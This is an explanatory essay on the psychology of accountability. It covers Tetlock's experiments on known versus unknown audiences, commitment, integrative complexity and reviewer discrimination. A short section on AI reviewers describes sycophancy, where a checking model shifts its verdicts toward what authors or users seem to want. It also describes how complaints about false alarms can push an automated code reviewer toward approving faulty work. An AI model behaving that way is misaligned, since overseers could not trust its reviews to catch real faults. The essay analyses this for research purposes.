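# Accountability to an Unknown Audience and Careful Judgment in Human and AI Reviewers

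## What accountability means in the experiments and how careful judgment is measured

In the psychology of judgment, accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain and justify a judgment to someone else. Suppose a reviewer for a scientific journal knows that an editor will telephone to ask about their report on a submitted paper. If the reviewer has already heard the editor praise the paper, a favourable report will be easy to defend. If the reviewer does not know what the editor thinks, neither verdict is sure to be easy to defend, so the reviewer has some reason to look for the objections that a sensible person might raise to each.

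The reviewer's audience here is the editor, to whom the reviewer must justify the judgment. An audience is known if the person judging knows its views on the matter beforehand, and unknown otherwise. A reviewer who knows the editor's name and whole career still faces an unknown audience if they don't know the editor's views on the matter.

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, did much of the early work on this difference in the 1980s. He and his co-workers argued that people tend to examine their own reasoning more critically when they don't know their audience's opinion, and to drift toward that opinion when they do. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Language models now check a good deal of work too, which raises the question of whether a similar pressure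 could make them more careful.

### How experimenters make people accountable

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, used what became a standard method. Their 325 subjects gave opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action quotas. The experimenters promised one group that their answers would be anonymous and untraceable. Researchers at another institution would do the analysis, and each subject wrote a self-chosen five-digit number instead of a name. The remaining subjects signed their names and learned that they would later have to "explain and justify" their opinions to another subject in a taped conversation.

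Some of the accountable subjects heard nothing about their partner's opinions, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative on such issues. All subjects wrote down their thoughts on each issue and marked their position on rating scales. Every group was promised that the written thoughts would stay confidential, so only the scale answers were to go to the partner.

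Other experiments create accountability in different ways. In *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), subjects expected an interview with the researchers and signed a form allowing them to tape it, while the control group was told that even the experimenter would not know who had given which answers. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues had students write an essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade it themselves. Before grading, half of the students learned that they would have ten minutes to defend their grades to Chris Becker, a doctoral student who had won several writing awards. They knew a great deal about Becker but not whether Becker would like the essay, so Becker still counts as an unknown audience.

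People in the control groups have an explicit guarantee that they will never have to answer for anything they write, which few working reviewers have. So the experiments compare accountability with its near-total absence, and the difference they find may be larger than an employer would get by adding one more interview to a job that already has a supervisor.

The treatment is also a bundle. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, take from an earlier review by Lerner and Tetlock four separate things that can make a person feel accountable:

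- the mere presence of someone watching;
- identifiability, the expectation that others will trace an action or result to oneself;
- reason giving, the expectation of having to explain oneself;
- evaluation, the expectation that consequences will follow from someone's assessment.

A signature makes a subject identifiable, and an upcoming interview requires the subject to give reasons. The interview may also suggest evaluation, whether or not the experimenter intends that. When an experiment combines these elements, its result alone cannot show which of them caused the effect. Wording may also matter. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or friendly curiosity into something closer to a prosecution. Such changes can also make the audience sound sympathetic,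 neutral or hostile.

### When the judge learns of it, and what the judge must answer for

One aspect of timing in the experiments is when people learn that they are accountable. Accountability is predecisional if the judge learns of it before seeing the evidence or taking a position. A journal reviewer has predecisional accountability if they hear about the editor's call before opening the paper, but not if they hear about it only after filing the report.

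The other is when people commit themselves to a position. Tetlock and colleagues told all their accountable subjects about the conversation before anyone took a stand, but varied the order of the tasks. Half the subjects listed their thoughts before marking their positions, and the other half marked their positions first. The second group had therefore already committed to a position when they listed their thoughts, even though they had known about the audience beforehand.

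The order matters because people can respond to accountability in different ways. Tetlock and colleagues expected uncommitted people facing an unknown audience to engage in preemptive self-criticism, which means looking for objections to their own view before others can raise them. They expected uncommitted people facing a known audience to conform, moving their stated view toward the one the audience holds, or that they think it holds. They expected people who had already committed themselves to engage in defensive bolstering, which means gathering reasons for the position they had taken. The results broadly supported these predictions. The responses can also mix, since someone facing an unknown audience may guess at its opinion, lean that way, and still think hard about objections.

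"More accountability" is too vague to be a recommendation. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his account, accountability helps only when people respect their audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

People can also be asked to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or be judged on how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) applies this distinction to intelligence analysts. An agency can check whether an analyst described the reliability of the sources and separated evidence from assumption, or it can wait to see whether the forecast came true. Most real systems combine the two.

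In experiments, process accountability often overlaps with accountability to an unknown audience. Patil and colleagues observe that in most laboratory studies of process accountability, the subjects do not know what their evaluators would count as a good procedure. People in organisations usually do know, because there is a manual, a checklist or a house style that newcomers soon learn. An employee who must justify a procedure to a manager, and knows which procedure the manager prefers, is in effect facing a known audience. A finding that process accountability helps in the laboratory therefore does not show that a checklist will help in an office.

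### Scoring the structure of reasoning

Experimenters usually measure how self-critically someone has thought by scoring the integrative complexity of their reasoning. Trained scorers read what the person has written and rate it from 1 to 7 for how many considerations it distinguishes (differentiation) and how far it connects them (integration).

Tetlock and colleagues print three answers on capital punishment that show how the scale works. In the answer that scored 1, the writer calls the death penalty barbaric, appeals to the commandment against killing, and claims not to understand why anyone finds this difficult. The writer of the answer that scored 3 is torn, because some crimes seem to call for the ultimate penalty but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. This writer states both considerations without connecting them. In the answer that scored 5, the writer first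 explains why people disagree, noting that victims and criminals see the matter differently and that leniency is sometimes justified. The writer then combines these considerations into a rule, supporting execution only where guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is especially vicious.

A score of 7 requires even richer connections, such as an awareness of complex trade-offs between values, and no subject earned one. The group averages in that experiment all lay between about 1.3 and 2.1, near the bottom of the scale, so the differences were between people who mostly saw one side and people who somewhat more often saw two. Two scorers rated the answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.87. One scorer did not know the hypotheses or which group an answer came from, and that scorer's rating was used when the two disagreed.

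The same experiment used a second, cruder measure, in which higher scores mean more one-sided thinking. The researchers sorted each person's thoughts into liberal, conservative and neutral ones, then divided the larger of the liberal and conservative counts by the total number of thoughts. A subject with three liberal thoughts and one neutral thought scores 0.75, and a subject with only liberal thoughts scores 1. The two measures had a strong negative correlation (−0.80), so subjects who scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

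Both are measures of form. The University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* says that complexity scoring looks at the structure of thought "while ignoring the contents". An opponent of the death penalty can score 5 and a supporter 1, or the reverse. More importantly for reviewing, an answer can score high and be wrong. A reviewer might weigh the elegance of the method against the thin exposition, reconcile the two in a subtle paragraph, and recommend a false theorem for publication. Another who writes only "the proof divides by zero in line 12" would score 1, because the review names one consideration and connects it to nothing, but the review is correct and complete if line 12 does divide by zero. Tetlock and Boettger caution that encouraging complex thought can create bias in some settings as well as remove it in others.

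### Scoring whether the judgment is right

Correctness has to be measured separately, using questions that have known answers. The capital punishment study could not have measured it, because the researchers had no answer key for the opinions. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed subjects real people's replies to 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict other replies by the same people. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that were right.

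They could also compare accuracy with confidence. Psychologists call the match between the two calibration. A reviewer who is "90% sure" of each of a hundred verdicts is well calibrated if ninety are right and overconfident if only seventy are. Calibration helps readers decide how much weight to give a review, but a useless reviewer can also be well calibrated. If one paper in ten is faulty, a reviewer who gives every paper a 10% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the editor tell which ones are faulty.

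The most informative single figure for a reviewer is discrimination, which is the share of faulty work the reviewer flags minus the share of sound work the reviewer flags. Medical statisticians call this Youden's index. Suppose reviewer A flags 80% of faulty work and 50% of sound work, while reviewer B flags 60% of faulty work and 10% of sound work. A's discrimination is 30 points and B's is 50, so B is better at telling faulty work from sound, although A is stricter. An editor who looked only at the faulty work would think A was the more careful reviewer, because A flags more of it. The table adds a third reviewer who never flags anything.

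| Reviewer | Faulty work flagged | Sound work flagged | Discrimination | Accuracy if half the work is faulty | Accuracy if a tenth is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 65% | 53% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 75% | 87% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 50% | 90% |

The last column shows why accuracy alone is not enough. When faults are rare, the reviewer who flags nothing is the most accurate of the three, yet scores zero on discrimination, as does one who flags everything.

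Discrimination gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed faults and a percentage point of false alarms, although one sometimes matters more than the other. Tetlock and Mellers describe the intelligence analyst who defends a mistaken warning by arguing that underestimating an enemy is far worse than overestimating one. Reviewer A could offer the same defence. If half the work is faulty, A is the better choice only when a missed fault does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. If a tenth is faulty, a missed fault must do more than eighteen times as much harm. That may well be true for the safety checks on an aircraft, but even then A is no better at seeing which work is faulty.

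The distinction matters for every claim that accountability makes reviewers more careful. A reviewer who expects questions may flag more of everything. The report will then look more critical, and may even score higher for complexity, while the reviewer gets no better, or gets worse, at telling real problems from false ones.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model that checks or scores work by a person or another model. It might decide whether to approve a proposed change to a program, or mark an answer to a mathematics problem. Developers can influence the model through instructions or training. Instructions are text that the model receives along with the work, such as "a senior engineer will question you about this review". They leave the model itself unchanged and affect it only while the text is in its input. Training changes the model's internal numerical settings over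 many rounds. In these rounds, the model produces reviews, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce reviews like those that scored well. The change persists in later uses, whatever the instructions.

A grader is the person, model or program whose score trains or assesses the AI reviewer. It is the closest thing to an audience in training, but it resembles one only loosely. The human subjects in the experiments expected a conversation, with their reputation and some pride at stake. It is unsettled whether a sentence in an instruction gives a model anything comparable, but researchers can measure whether the model's reviews change and whether they get better.

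Conformity in people resembles sycophancy in AI models, which is the tendency to shift an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. Tetlock and Mellers worry about "sycophantic attitude shifting" among human analysts who want to keep politicians satisfied. An AI reviewer that approves work because its author sounds confident makes much the same mistake.

The mistake is most serious where a checker has no opponent. In a trial, each side's lawyer searches the other side's case for errors. In his conversation with Beck, Tetlock made a similar point about American government, where Congress and the courts are supposed to keep second-guessing the executive, which in principle provokes more complex thought. A model that approves code at the end of an automated process usually has no such opponent. The code's author will complain if the model rejects sound work but has no reason to object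 if it passes faulty work, and the fault may surface months later or never. The model's overseers therefore hear about false alarms far more often than misses, and if they adjust it in response to complaints, they will push it toward approval.

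## The case that unknown audiences prompt self-criticism and known ones conformity

Psychologists who studied judgment in the 1970s and early 1980s mostly had people solve problems alone, without answering to anyone for their solutions. In *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*, Tetlock (1985) complained that this research virtually ignored the setting in which people make decisions, where they usually have a boss, a client or a committee to satisfy. He proposed studying people as politicians, who have to keep the approval of others, as well as processors of information. The predictions about known and unknown audiences come from the theory he built on this idea, the social contingency model of judgment and choice.

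### Careful thought as a last resort

The model's two main assumptions are that people always have to answer to others for their conduct and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. It also draws on the view of people as "cognitive misers", who prefer whatever solution takes the least mental effort. An audience's effect on someone's thinking therefore depends on which low-effort way of pleasing that audience is available.

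A journal reviewer who knows that the editor likes a paper can adopt the same opinion. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic, taking the position the audience will obviously accept without weighing the arguments. A reviewer who doesn't know the editor's opinion can't do this, so preemptive self-criticism becomes the best way to prepare for discussing the paper with the editor. Neither response appeals to a reviewer who has already praised the paper to the editor, because people don't like to seem to lack the courage of their convictions. Such a reviewer resorts to defensive bolstering, looking for reasons to justify the praise.

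On this account, people who want approval with little effort think carefully only when they have no easier way to get it. If that is right, the right review setting could get careful work from ordinary reviewers, even if they don't care about the truth. But the prediction fails if the designer has overlooked an easier option. Tetlock and colleagues named one in their 1989 paper. Someone who faces an unknown audience can move to the middle of the scale, where no audience is very far away, and stop thinking.

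The model appealed partly because it explained results that seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise than negotiators who did not. In other experiments, accountable subjects showed weaker versions of several familiar biases, and in still others they kept defending decisions that had gone wrong. According to the model, the negotiators knew that their constituents wanted toughness, the less biased subjects did not know what their audience wanted, and the subjects who defended bad decisions had already committed to them. Since the model was designed to fit these results, a better test is an experiment that varies what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a stand.

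Tetlock also saw a use for the idea in government, and singled out multiple advocacy, a proposal by the political scientist Alexander George, as particularly worth investigating. Under this proposal, advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured and balanced debate before the leadership decides. George considered it crucial that the advocates do not know what the leaders think. If a president opens the meeting by announcing a preference, the advocates are addressing an audience whose views they know.

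### The 1983 experiment

Tetlock (1983) ran the first test in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*. Kunka (1985) described it in detail in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* because he used its design in his own doctoral research.

Tetlock's subjects all wrote down their thoughts on three controversial social issues, then gave their positions in a short questionnaire. One group heard nothing about an audience. The others expected to meet another subject face to face afterwards, and to explain and justify their questionnaire answers. Some of them knew nothing about this partner's opinions, while others had learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Tetlock assured the accountable subjects that the partner would see the questionnaire but not the thoughts.

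Subjects with a liberal partner gave more liberal answers than the group with no audience, and subjects with a conservative partner gave more conservative ones. The thoughts both groups wrote down privately were no more complex than those of the group with no audience. Subjects who did not know their partner's views wrote significantly more complex thoughts than any other group. Tetlock also found that subjects who knew their partner's views had shifted much further in their questionnaire answers than in their private thoughts, which suggests that much of the conformity was for show.

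Tetlock had expected people with an unknown audience to move toward the middle as well as think harder. Their answers were instead slightly more liberal than those of the group with no audience, although the difference was not statistically significant. He suggested that they had guessed their partner was probably liberal because the partner was a university student. Kunka suggests that they already saw themselves as moderate and felt no need to move. The difference may be noise, so there is little reason to prefer either explanation.

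Kunka's more serious complaint about the known audiences is that Tetlock's data do not show where each subject started. Suppose a conservative student learns that the partner is liberal, and then gives a more liberal answer. The student may want to agree with the partner, or may want to look reasonable by moving toward the middle, and either motive would make the answer more liberal. Cialdini and colleagues in 1973, and Hass in 1975, had separated these motives by telling some subjects to expect a person who shared their view but held it more strongly. Someone who wanted only to conform should then become more extreme. These subjects moved slightly toward the centre, and the researchers concluded that both pressures were at work. Some of what Tetlock measured as conformity may therefore be moderation, and his group averages cannot show how much.

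### Adding commitment

Every subject in the 1983 study wrote before taking a stand, so it could not test what happens after people commit themselves. To test this, Tetlock and colleagues had half of their subjects mark the scales first in a 1989 study. Combining the two orders with four audiences (none, unknown, liberal, conservative) gave eight groups of about forty people.

The four issues were affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze, and tuition fees at the University of California. The liberal partner supported the quotas and the freeze and opposed capital punishment and the tuition fees, while the conservative partner took the opposite positions. Subjects had five minutes to write their thoughts on each issue. They marked their stands on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good), which the researchers averaged so that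 a higher figure means a more liberal stand.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among subjects who wrote their thoughts first, those with an unknown audience averaged 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for those with no audience. They also scored significantly higher than subjects with a liberal or a conservative audience. The effect was significant on three of the four issues, and the fourth, tuition fees, showed a difference in the same direction. Known audiences instead changed people's stands, which moved from 4.80 to 5.49 for the liberal partner and to 4.37 for the conservative one.

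The unknown audience made subjects' thoughts more balanced but barely changed their average stand (4.68, against 4.80 with no audience). This is evidence against the worry that people would choose moderate positions to be safe. If every subject had moved the same fraction of the way toward the midpoint of 4, the average would have moved by that fraction too, and it moved only about 15% of the way. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that these subjects reached "balanced, middle-ground policy stands", but there is little sign of this in their table.

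The comparison between unknown and known audiences is the best-controlled part of the experiment, because the accountable subjects differed only in what they had heard about the partner. The signature and the taped conversation were the same for all of them, and they reported much the same feelings whatever they had heard. They were more nervous than the subjects with no audience (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and had more fun (3.93 against 3.15). So the signature, the taping and the nervousness cannot explain why subjects with an unknown audience thought in more complex ways than the other accountable subjects.

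Still, every partner whose views the subjects knew was a consistent partisan. A partner known to be torn on these issues might also have led people to consider both sides. If so, they do this because they expect that a one-sided answer will not satisfy the audience, and not knowing the audience's views is only one reason to expect that.

### After people have taken a stand

Every kind of audience lowered complexity among subjects who had marked their stands first. Those with no audience averaged 1.64, and the three accountable groups averaged between 1.32 and 1.47. The evidence is weakest for the conservative audience. The paper gives a p-value of .05 for that drop, which fits a one-sided test, but a two-sided test on the same figures gives about .10. The cruder measure of one-sidedness also supports the prediction less firmly, since only the liberal audience reliably raised it (0.92, against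 0.86 with no audience).

The effect of commitment is clearest with an unknown audience. Two groups expected the same conversation, but the one that wrote before marking the scales averaged 2.05, while the one that marked the scales before writing averaged 1.39. That difference of 0.66 is larger than the 0.49 difference between having an unknown audience and having none. An organisation that hides the boss's opinion but asks reviewers for a verdict before their reasons could therefore lose slightly more than it gained by hiding the opinion.

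The content of the thoughts supports the same conclusion. Most subjects were liberal, and those who listed their thoughts after taking a stand listed more liberal thoughts per issue than those who listed them before (2.16 against 1.72). Their thoughts also matched their stands more closely, with a correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal stands of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for those who listed their thoughts first.

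In *The Trapped Administrator*, Fox and Staw (1979) had found something similar in decisions about resources. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Accountable subjects found it harder than unaccountable ones to write off what they had already spent and to admit a mistake.

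A sceptical board's view is fairly clear, so if people always conformed to views they knew, these decision makers should have cut their losses. Their earlier commitment seems to have led them to argue with the board instead. However, the result is indirect evidence about reasoning, because it concerns where people put resources. Job insecurity also gives people a separate reason not to admit failure. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis cites a later experiment (Simonson and Staw, 1992) as further evidence that accountability can make people more defensive and more attached to sunk costs.

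### Results the model did not predict

The model's predictions were least accurate on conformity. If agreeing with the audience is an effortless shortcut, it should need no time for thought, and subjects who marked the scales straight away should have shifted toward their partner's views as much as those who wrote first. They hardly shifted. When subjects marked the scales first, the average stands of those with a liberal partner and those with a conservative one were 0.04 points apart. The gap was 1.12 points when subjects first spent up to twenty minutes writing about the issues.

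Tetlock and colleagues concluded that much of the conformity came from real perspective-taking. They thought that people preparing for the conversation tried to imagine how the partner saw the issues, which brought the partner's arguments to mind more easily when they judged their own position. A statistical check partly supports this, because the partner's effect on people's stands shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written. But the adjustment cannot show whether the thoughts or the stand came first, since a student who has already decided to agree with a conservative partner might well write down conservative thoughts in preparation.

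Tetlock has since allowed for both kinds of conformity. In his interview with Beck, which Government Executive (2017) also carried, he said that some people deliberately adopt the audience's view and "snap back" when the audience goes away. Others drift without noticing toward what they take to be "the social center of gravity". The 1983 results look more like deliberate agreement, and the 1989 results look at least partly like drift. A reviewer who drifts into the editor's view by imagining it sympathetically will not think of this as flattery, so an instruction to be honest may have no effect.

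Tetlock and colleagues had expected that taking a stand would by itself make people think more simply afterwards, even anonymously, because people like to seem consistent to themselves. But subjects with no audience did not think more simply after taking a stand (1.64 after, 1.56 before). People did so only when they also expected to defend the stand to somebody. On this evidence, jotting down a private first impression may be harmless for reviewers, as long as nobody will hold them to it.

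The results for the conservative audience fit less well with the claim that an unknown audience has a special effect. Among subjects who wrote first, one-sidedness was 0.75 with an unknown audience and 0.74 with a conservative one, compared with 0.82 with either no audience or a liberal one. On this measure, subjects who knew their partner was conservative had thoughts just as mixed as those who didn't know their partner's views.

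The sample's politics probably explain this. Subjects listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so conservative thoughts often served as qualifications to a liberal argument. A liberal student who imagines what a conservative partner will say writes down thoughts from both sides, unlike one who prepares for a liberal partner. Subjects averaged 0.93 conservative thoughts per issue when they expected a conservative partner and 0.49 when they expected a liberal one. A known opponent therefore seems able to have part of the effect of an unknown audience, at least on people who start out on the other side. The unknown audience still produced higher complexity scores (2.05 against 1.76).

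Subjects who disagreed with their partner did not always think in more complex ways. Among those with a liberal partner, subjects who took more conservative positions tended to write more complex thoughts (a correlation of 0.24). Among those with a conservative partner, subjects who took liberal positions showed no such tendency. Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the mostly liberal setting rather than to any difference between liberals and conservatives. A liberal student who disagreed with a conservative partner still agreed with most of the other subjects, and perhaps felt little need to prepare.

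The researchers also expected personality to matter, but it mostly did not. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they were no less self-critical than others when they faced an unknown audience and no more defensive after taking a stand. Socially anxious people seemed to respond more strongly. They wrote more complex thoughts than calmer subjects when the audience was unknown, and simpler ones when they had to defend a stand to a conservative. These two correlations deserve little weight, because they come from groups of about forty and were picked from many that the researchers tried. The paper also prints a minus sign before both, although it describes them as running in opposite directions.

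### How much half a point is worth

Psychologists would usually call this half-point rise on a seven-point scale large, because subjects' scores varied little. The published test statistic implies a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations between the group with an unknown audience and the group with none. The researchers averaged each person's scores over four issues, which reduced noise and somewhat inflated that figure.

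The size of the effect is easier to judge as a share of answers. If every answer had scored either 1 (one side of the issue) or 3 (two sides, unconnected), the rise from 1.56 to 2.05 would mean that two-sided answers went from 28% of the total to just over half. Among people who had already taken a stand, the same unknown audience would have cut that share from 32% to about 20%. These percentages give a fair idea of how much changed, though the real distributions were different because the scorers also gave 2s and some higher scores.

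People with an unknown audience listed a combined 2.53 liberal and conservative thoughts per issue, the same number as people with no audience. For every nine answers, they listed about one more conservative thought and one fewer liberal thought. Most of the gain must therefore come from how people combined their thoughts within an answer, though neutral thoughts, which the researchers did not tabulate separately, may also have contributed.

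With averages this low, the gain probably came more from noticing a second side than from reconciling the two. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, an essay on open-minded thinking, treats this noticing as essentially the same as fairness to other views. According to the essay, it also accounts for much of the relationship between complexity scores and other measures. Noticing a second side is a small step, but it helps reviewers, who must think of an objection before they can weigh it.

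The setting limits how far the result generalizes. The subjects were students at a mostly liberal university who wrote about politics for a few minutes before a chat with another subject. They had no material to check for errors. Both experiments that support the full contrast between known and unknown audiences came from Tetlock, who proposed the model.

A later attempt to reproduce the central effect failed. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. One group was promised complete anonymity, and the other expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they did not know. Ploger found no evidence that the second group's statements were more complex (p = .324). A sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed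 an effect as large as the one found in 1989.

Capital punishment was already a familiar topic in 1989, and the effect still appeared there. This weakens one possible defense of the model, that students already have firm positions on abortion and guns, so Ploger was studying people who had committed themselves.

A better reason for caution is that significantly more students dropped out of the accountable group than out of the anonymous one (p = .007). Those who stayed were no longer a random half of the sample, and the students most affected by the prospect of a conversation may have left. If the socially anxious students were the ones who left, and if the shaky 1989 correlation holds, Ploger's study lost the people on whom an unknown audience has the strongest effect.

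## Whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say

All the complexity scores in these experiments come from thoughts that people wrote down for researchers to read. A subject who expects an awkward conversation may score higher because they really weigh both sides of capital punishment, or because they think as usual and then add a sentence about the other side to make their answer easier to defend.

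Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of the field, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, treats whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say as one of its main questions. The sceptical possibility is that it changes only what they say, through what Tetlock and Boettger call a "cautious response set", a general unwillingness to say anything extreme that might be hard to justify.

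The difference matters to an editor because a reviewer who thinks harder may find the division by zero in line 12, while one who only writes more cautiously will tone down the praise and still miss the error.

### What timing can show

To test whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say, researchers can vary when people learn that they will have to justify themselves. Suppose two reviewers read the same paper. One knows from the start that the editor will call and ask for a justification of the report, and the other finds out after reading the paper but before starting the report. When they write, both expect the same call and have the same reason to sound careful. If accountability changes only what people say, it should change both reports equally. If it changes how people take in evidence, it should help the first reviewer more, because the second read the paper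 without expecting the call.

The 1989 audience experiment did not make this comparison, because all its accountable subjects knew about the conversation from the start.

A reviewer who learns late that they will be held accountable may already have a private opinion and start defending it, which could cancel out any new caution. So if late warnings have no effect, that doesn't prove accountability never changes what people say. But if early and late warnings have different effects, the difference must come from something that happened while people were reading.

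### Three experiments that varied the timing

Tetlock (1983) made this comparison in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*. Subjects read conflicting evidence from a murder case and judged the defendant's guilt. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others the evidence for the defence. The order has no bearing on guilt, so any effect of order is a mistake, even though nobody knows the right verdict. People often give early evidence too much weight, which psychologists call a primacy effect.

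Subjects who did not expect to justify their verdicts relied on first impressions. According to Lerusse's (2024) summary in *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, accountability eliminated this effect when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts, but made no difference when they found out afterwards. Caution does not explain the result, because the people who found out afterwards had the same reason to be cautious and still relied on first impressions. Without that group, caution could have explained it, since answers closer to "I can't tell" depend less on the order of the evidence, however badly people have read it.

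Tetlock and Boettger add that accountability improved subjects' recall of the evidence. This is harder to explain as caution than a softened verdict is, because people can't choose to recall evidence they never took in. They can search their memories harder, though, so recall is an imperfect measure of how they read.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested a related idea in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. The results supported their predictions that people would rely more on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and arbitrary starting numbers under time pressure, and less when they feared that someone would evaluate their judgment. Time pressure limits how much people can think but leaves them free to hedge, so its effect suggests that these errors depend at least partly on how much people think.

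Tetlock's next timing experiment, *A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985), dealt with judgments about other people. Subjects read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned that the writer had either chosen the position or been assigned it. They then judged what the writer believed. Readers tend to treat even an assigned essay as good evidence of its writer's opinions, an error known as overattribution. Subjects who were not accountable made this error, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would be accountable. Those who knew beforehand paid more attention to whether the writer had chosen the position.

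The 1985 work also suggests that expecting to talk to someone does not by itself make people more careful. Tetlock and colleagues report that overattribution became worse when people expected only to pass on their impressions to somebody who knew nothing about the subject. Such a listener lacks the knowledge to object, so a reviewer who writes a summary for a newcomer may feel less need for caution than one who must answer to an informed editor, although both have to explain themselves.

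A person can avoid both of these biases by refusing to commit to any view, so their disappearance does not show that anyone judged well. In the third experiment, Tetlock and Kim's personality study, subjects saw some of the test-takers' replies and predicted others, so their predictions could be checked against the actual replies. Tetlock and Kim promised one group anonymity, told a second group before it saw any replies that it would have to justify its responses, and told a third group this only afterwards. The subjects who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, made more accurate predictions and had more appropriate confidence in them than either of the other groups.

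The gain in accuracy is the best evidence in the three experiments that accountability can improve thinking, because people can't work out whether a stranger said yes or no to a question about parties just by being more cautious. The improvement in calibration is weaker evidence. People are usually overconfident, so they tend to look better calibrated if they simply claim to be less sure.

Accountability also seems to involve more than caring about the task. Tetlock and colleagues report that making a judgment more important has been found to increase overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it in the personality study.

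### The claim that complexity carried the effect

Tetlock and Kim argue that accountability made people's impressions more complex, which led to better predictions. This is plausible for the task. Suppose a test-taker enjoys parties but dislikes meeting strangers. Someone who sees this person simply as "sociable" will mispredict some of the later answers, while someone who has noticed the inconsistency may predict them correctly.

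The evidence for this explanation is a mediation analysis, which checks whether the effect of accountability shrinks among people whose impressions were equally complex. But the experimenters randomly assigned only accountability, not complexity. People who knew about the interview may have read the replies more slowly, which could have produced both richer descriptions and better predictions, even if the descriptions contributed nothing to the predictions. A stronger test would lead some people to form complex impressions without making them accountable, then measure whether they predicted better.

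Here too, the written thoughts may show only what subjects chose to report, but this is less of a concern than in an experiment without a late group. Both groups wrote for the same researchers and expected to justify the same responses, though one group learned this early and the other late. A wish to look thoughtful therefore can't easily explain why only the early group's impressions became more complex.

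### Which part of the interview matters

Timing does not show which aspect of an expected interview affects people. Sedikides and colleagues investigated this in four experiments in which students graded their own essays. In each one, accountable students gave themselves lower grades.

| Experiment | Students | Grade scale | Accountable | Unaccountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1 to 9 | 6.31 | 6.82 |
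| 2 | 82 | 1 to 11 | 7.71 | 9.43 |
| 3 | 150 | 1 to 11 | 7.21 | 8.27 |
| 4 | 115 | 1 to 11 | 7.09 | 7.79 |

In the third experiment, the figure for accountable students covers only those whom the reader, Chris Becker, could identify. Another group had to justify their grades in writing but would remain anonymous. Their average of 7.94 was not significantly different from the unaccountable students' 8.27. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on people being identifiable.

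That conclusion is tentative because 21 of the 49 students in the anonymous group who answered a question about having to explain their grades did not think they would have to. That belief may be why they behaved like unaccountable students. The groups also differed in more than anonymity, since one expected to face Becker and the other expected only to write.

In the second experiment, the researchers described Becker to some students as a star doctoral student and to others as a high school senior who hoped to go to college. Accountability lowered grades about equally in both cases, so the effect did not require an expert audience. In the fourth experiment, they described Becker as either very judgmental or very relaxed. Accountable students who expected the judgmental Becker averaged 6.37, and those who expected the relaxed one averaged 7.78. Describing Becker as judgmental did not lower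 the grades given by students who would never have to defend them. Those students averaged 8.08, so the drop required both a critical reader and an expected conversation with that reader.

Students who expected a judgmental reader also reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers (4.47 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale). These thoughts may have led them to grade themselves lower. However, the researchers asked about weaknesses after the students had graded themselves, and giving their own essay a poor grade could also have made students think about its faults.

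The size of the effect also varied between similar experiments. The published statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment and more than 2 in the second. In the second experiment, unaccountable students knew that Becker would read their anonymous grades, but it isn't clear why this change would make the difference more than four times as large.

It is hard to tell whether accountability changed what the students thought or only what they reported, mainly because the study didn't compare the grades students gave themselves with anyone else's. The accountable students may have judged their essays more accurately, or they may have given themselves lower grades to avoid sounding conceited in front of Becker. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate private reassessment from concern about another person's opinion. They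 suggest studying whether accountability still works in strictly private conditions, for example when people answer only to themselves or to an imagined moral authority.

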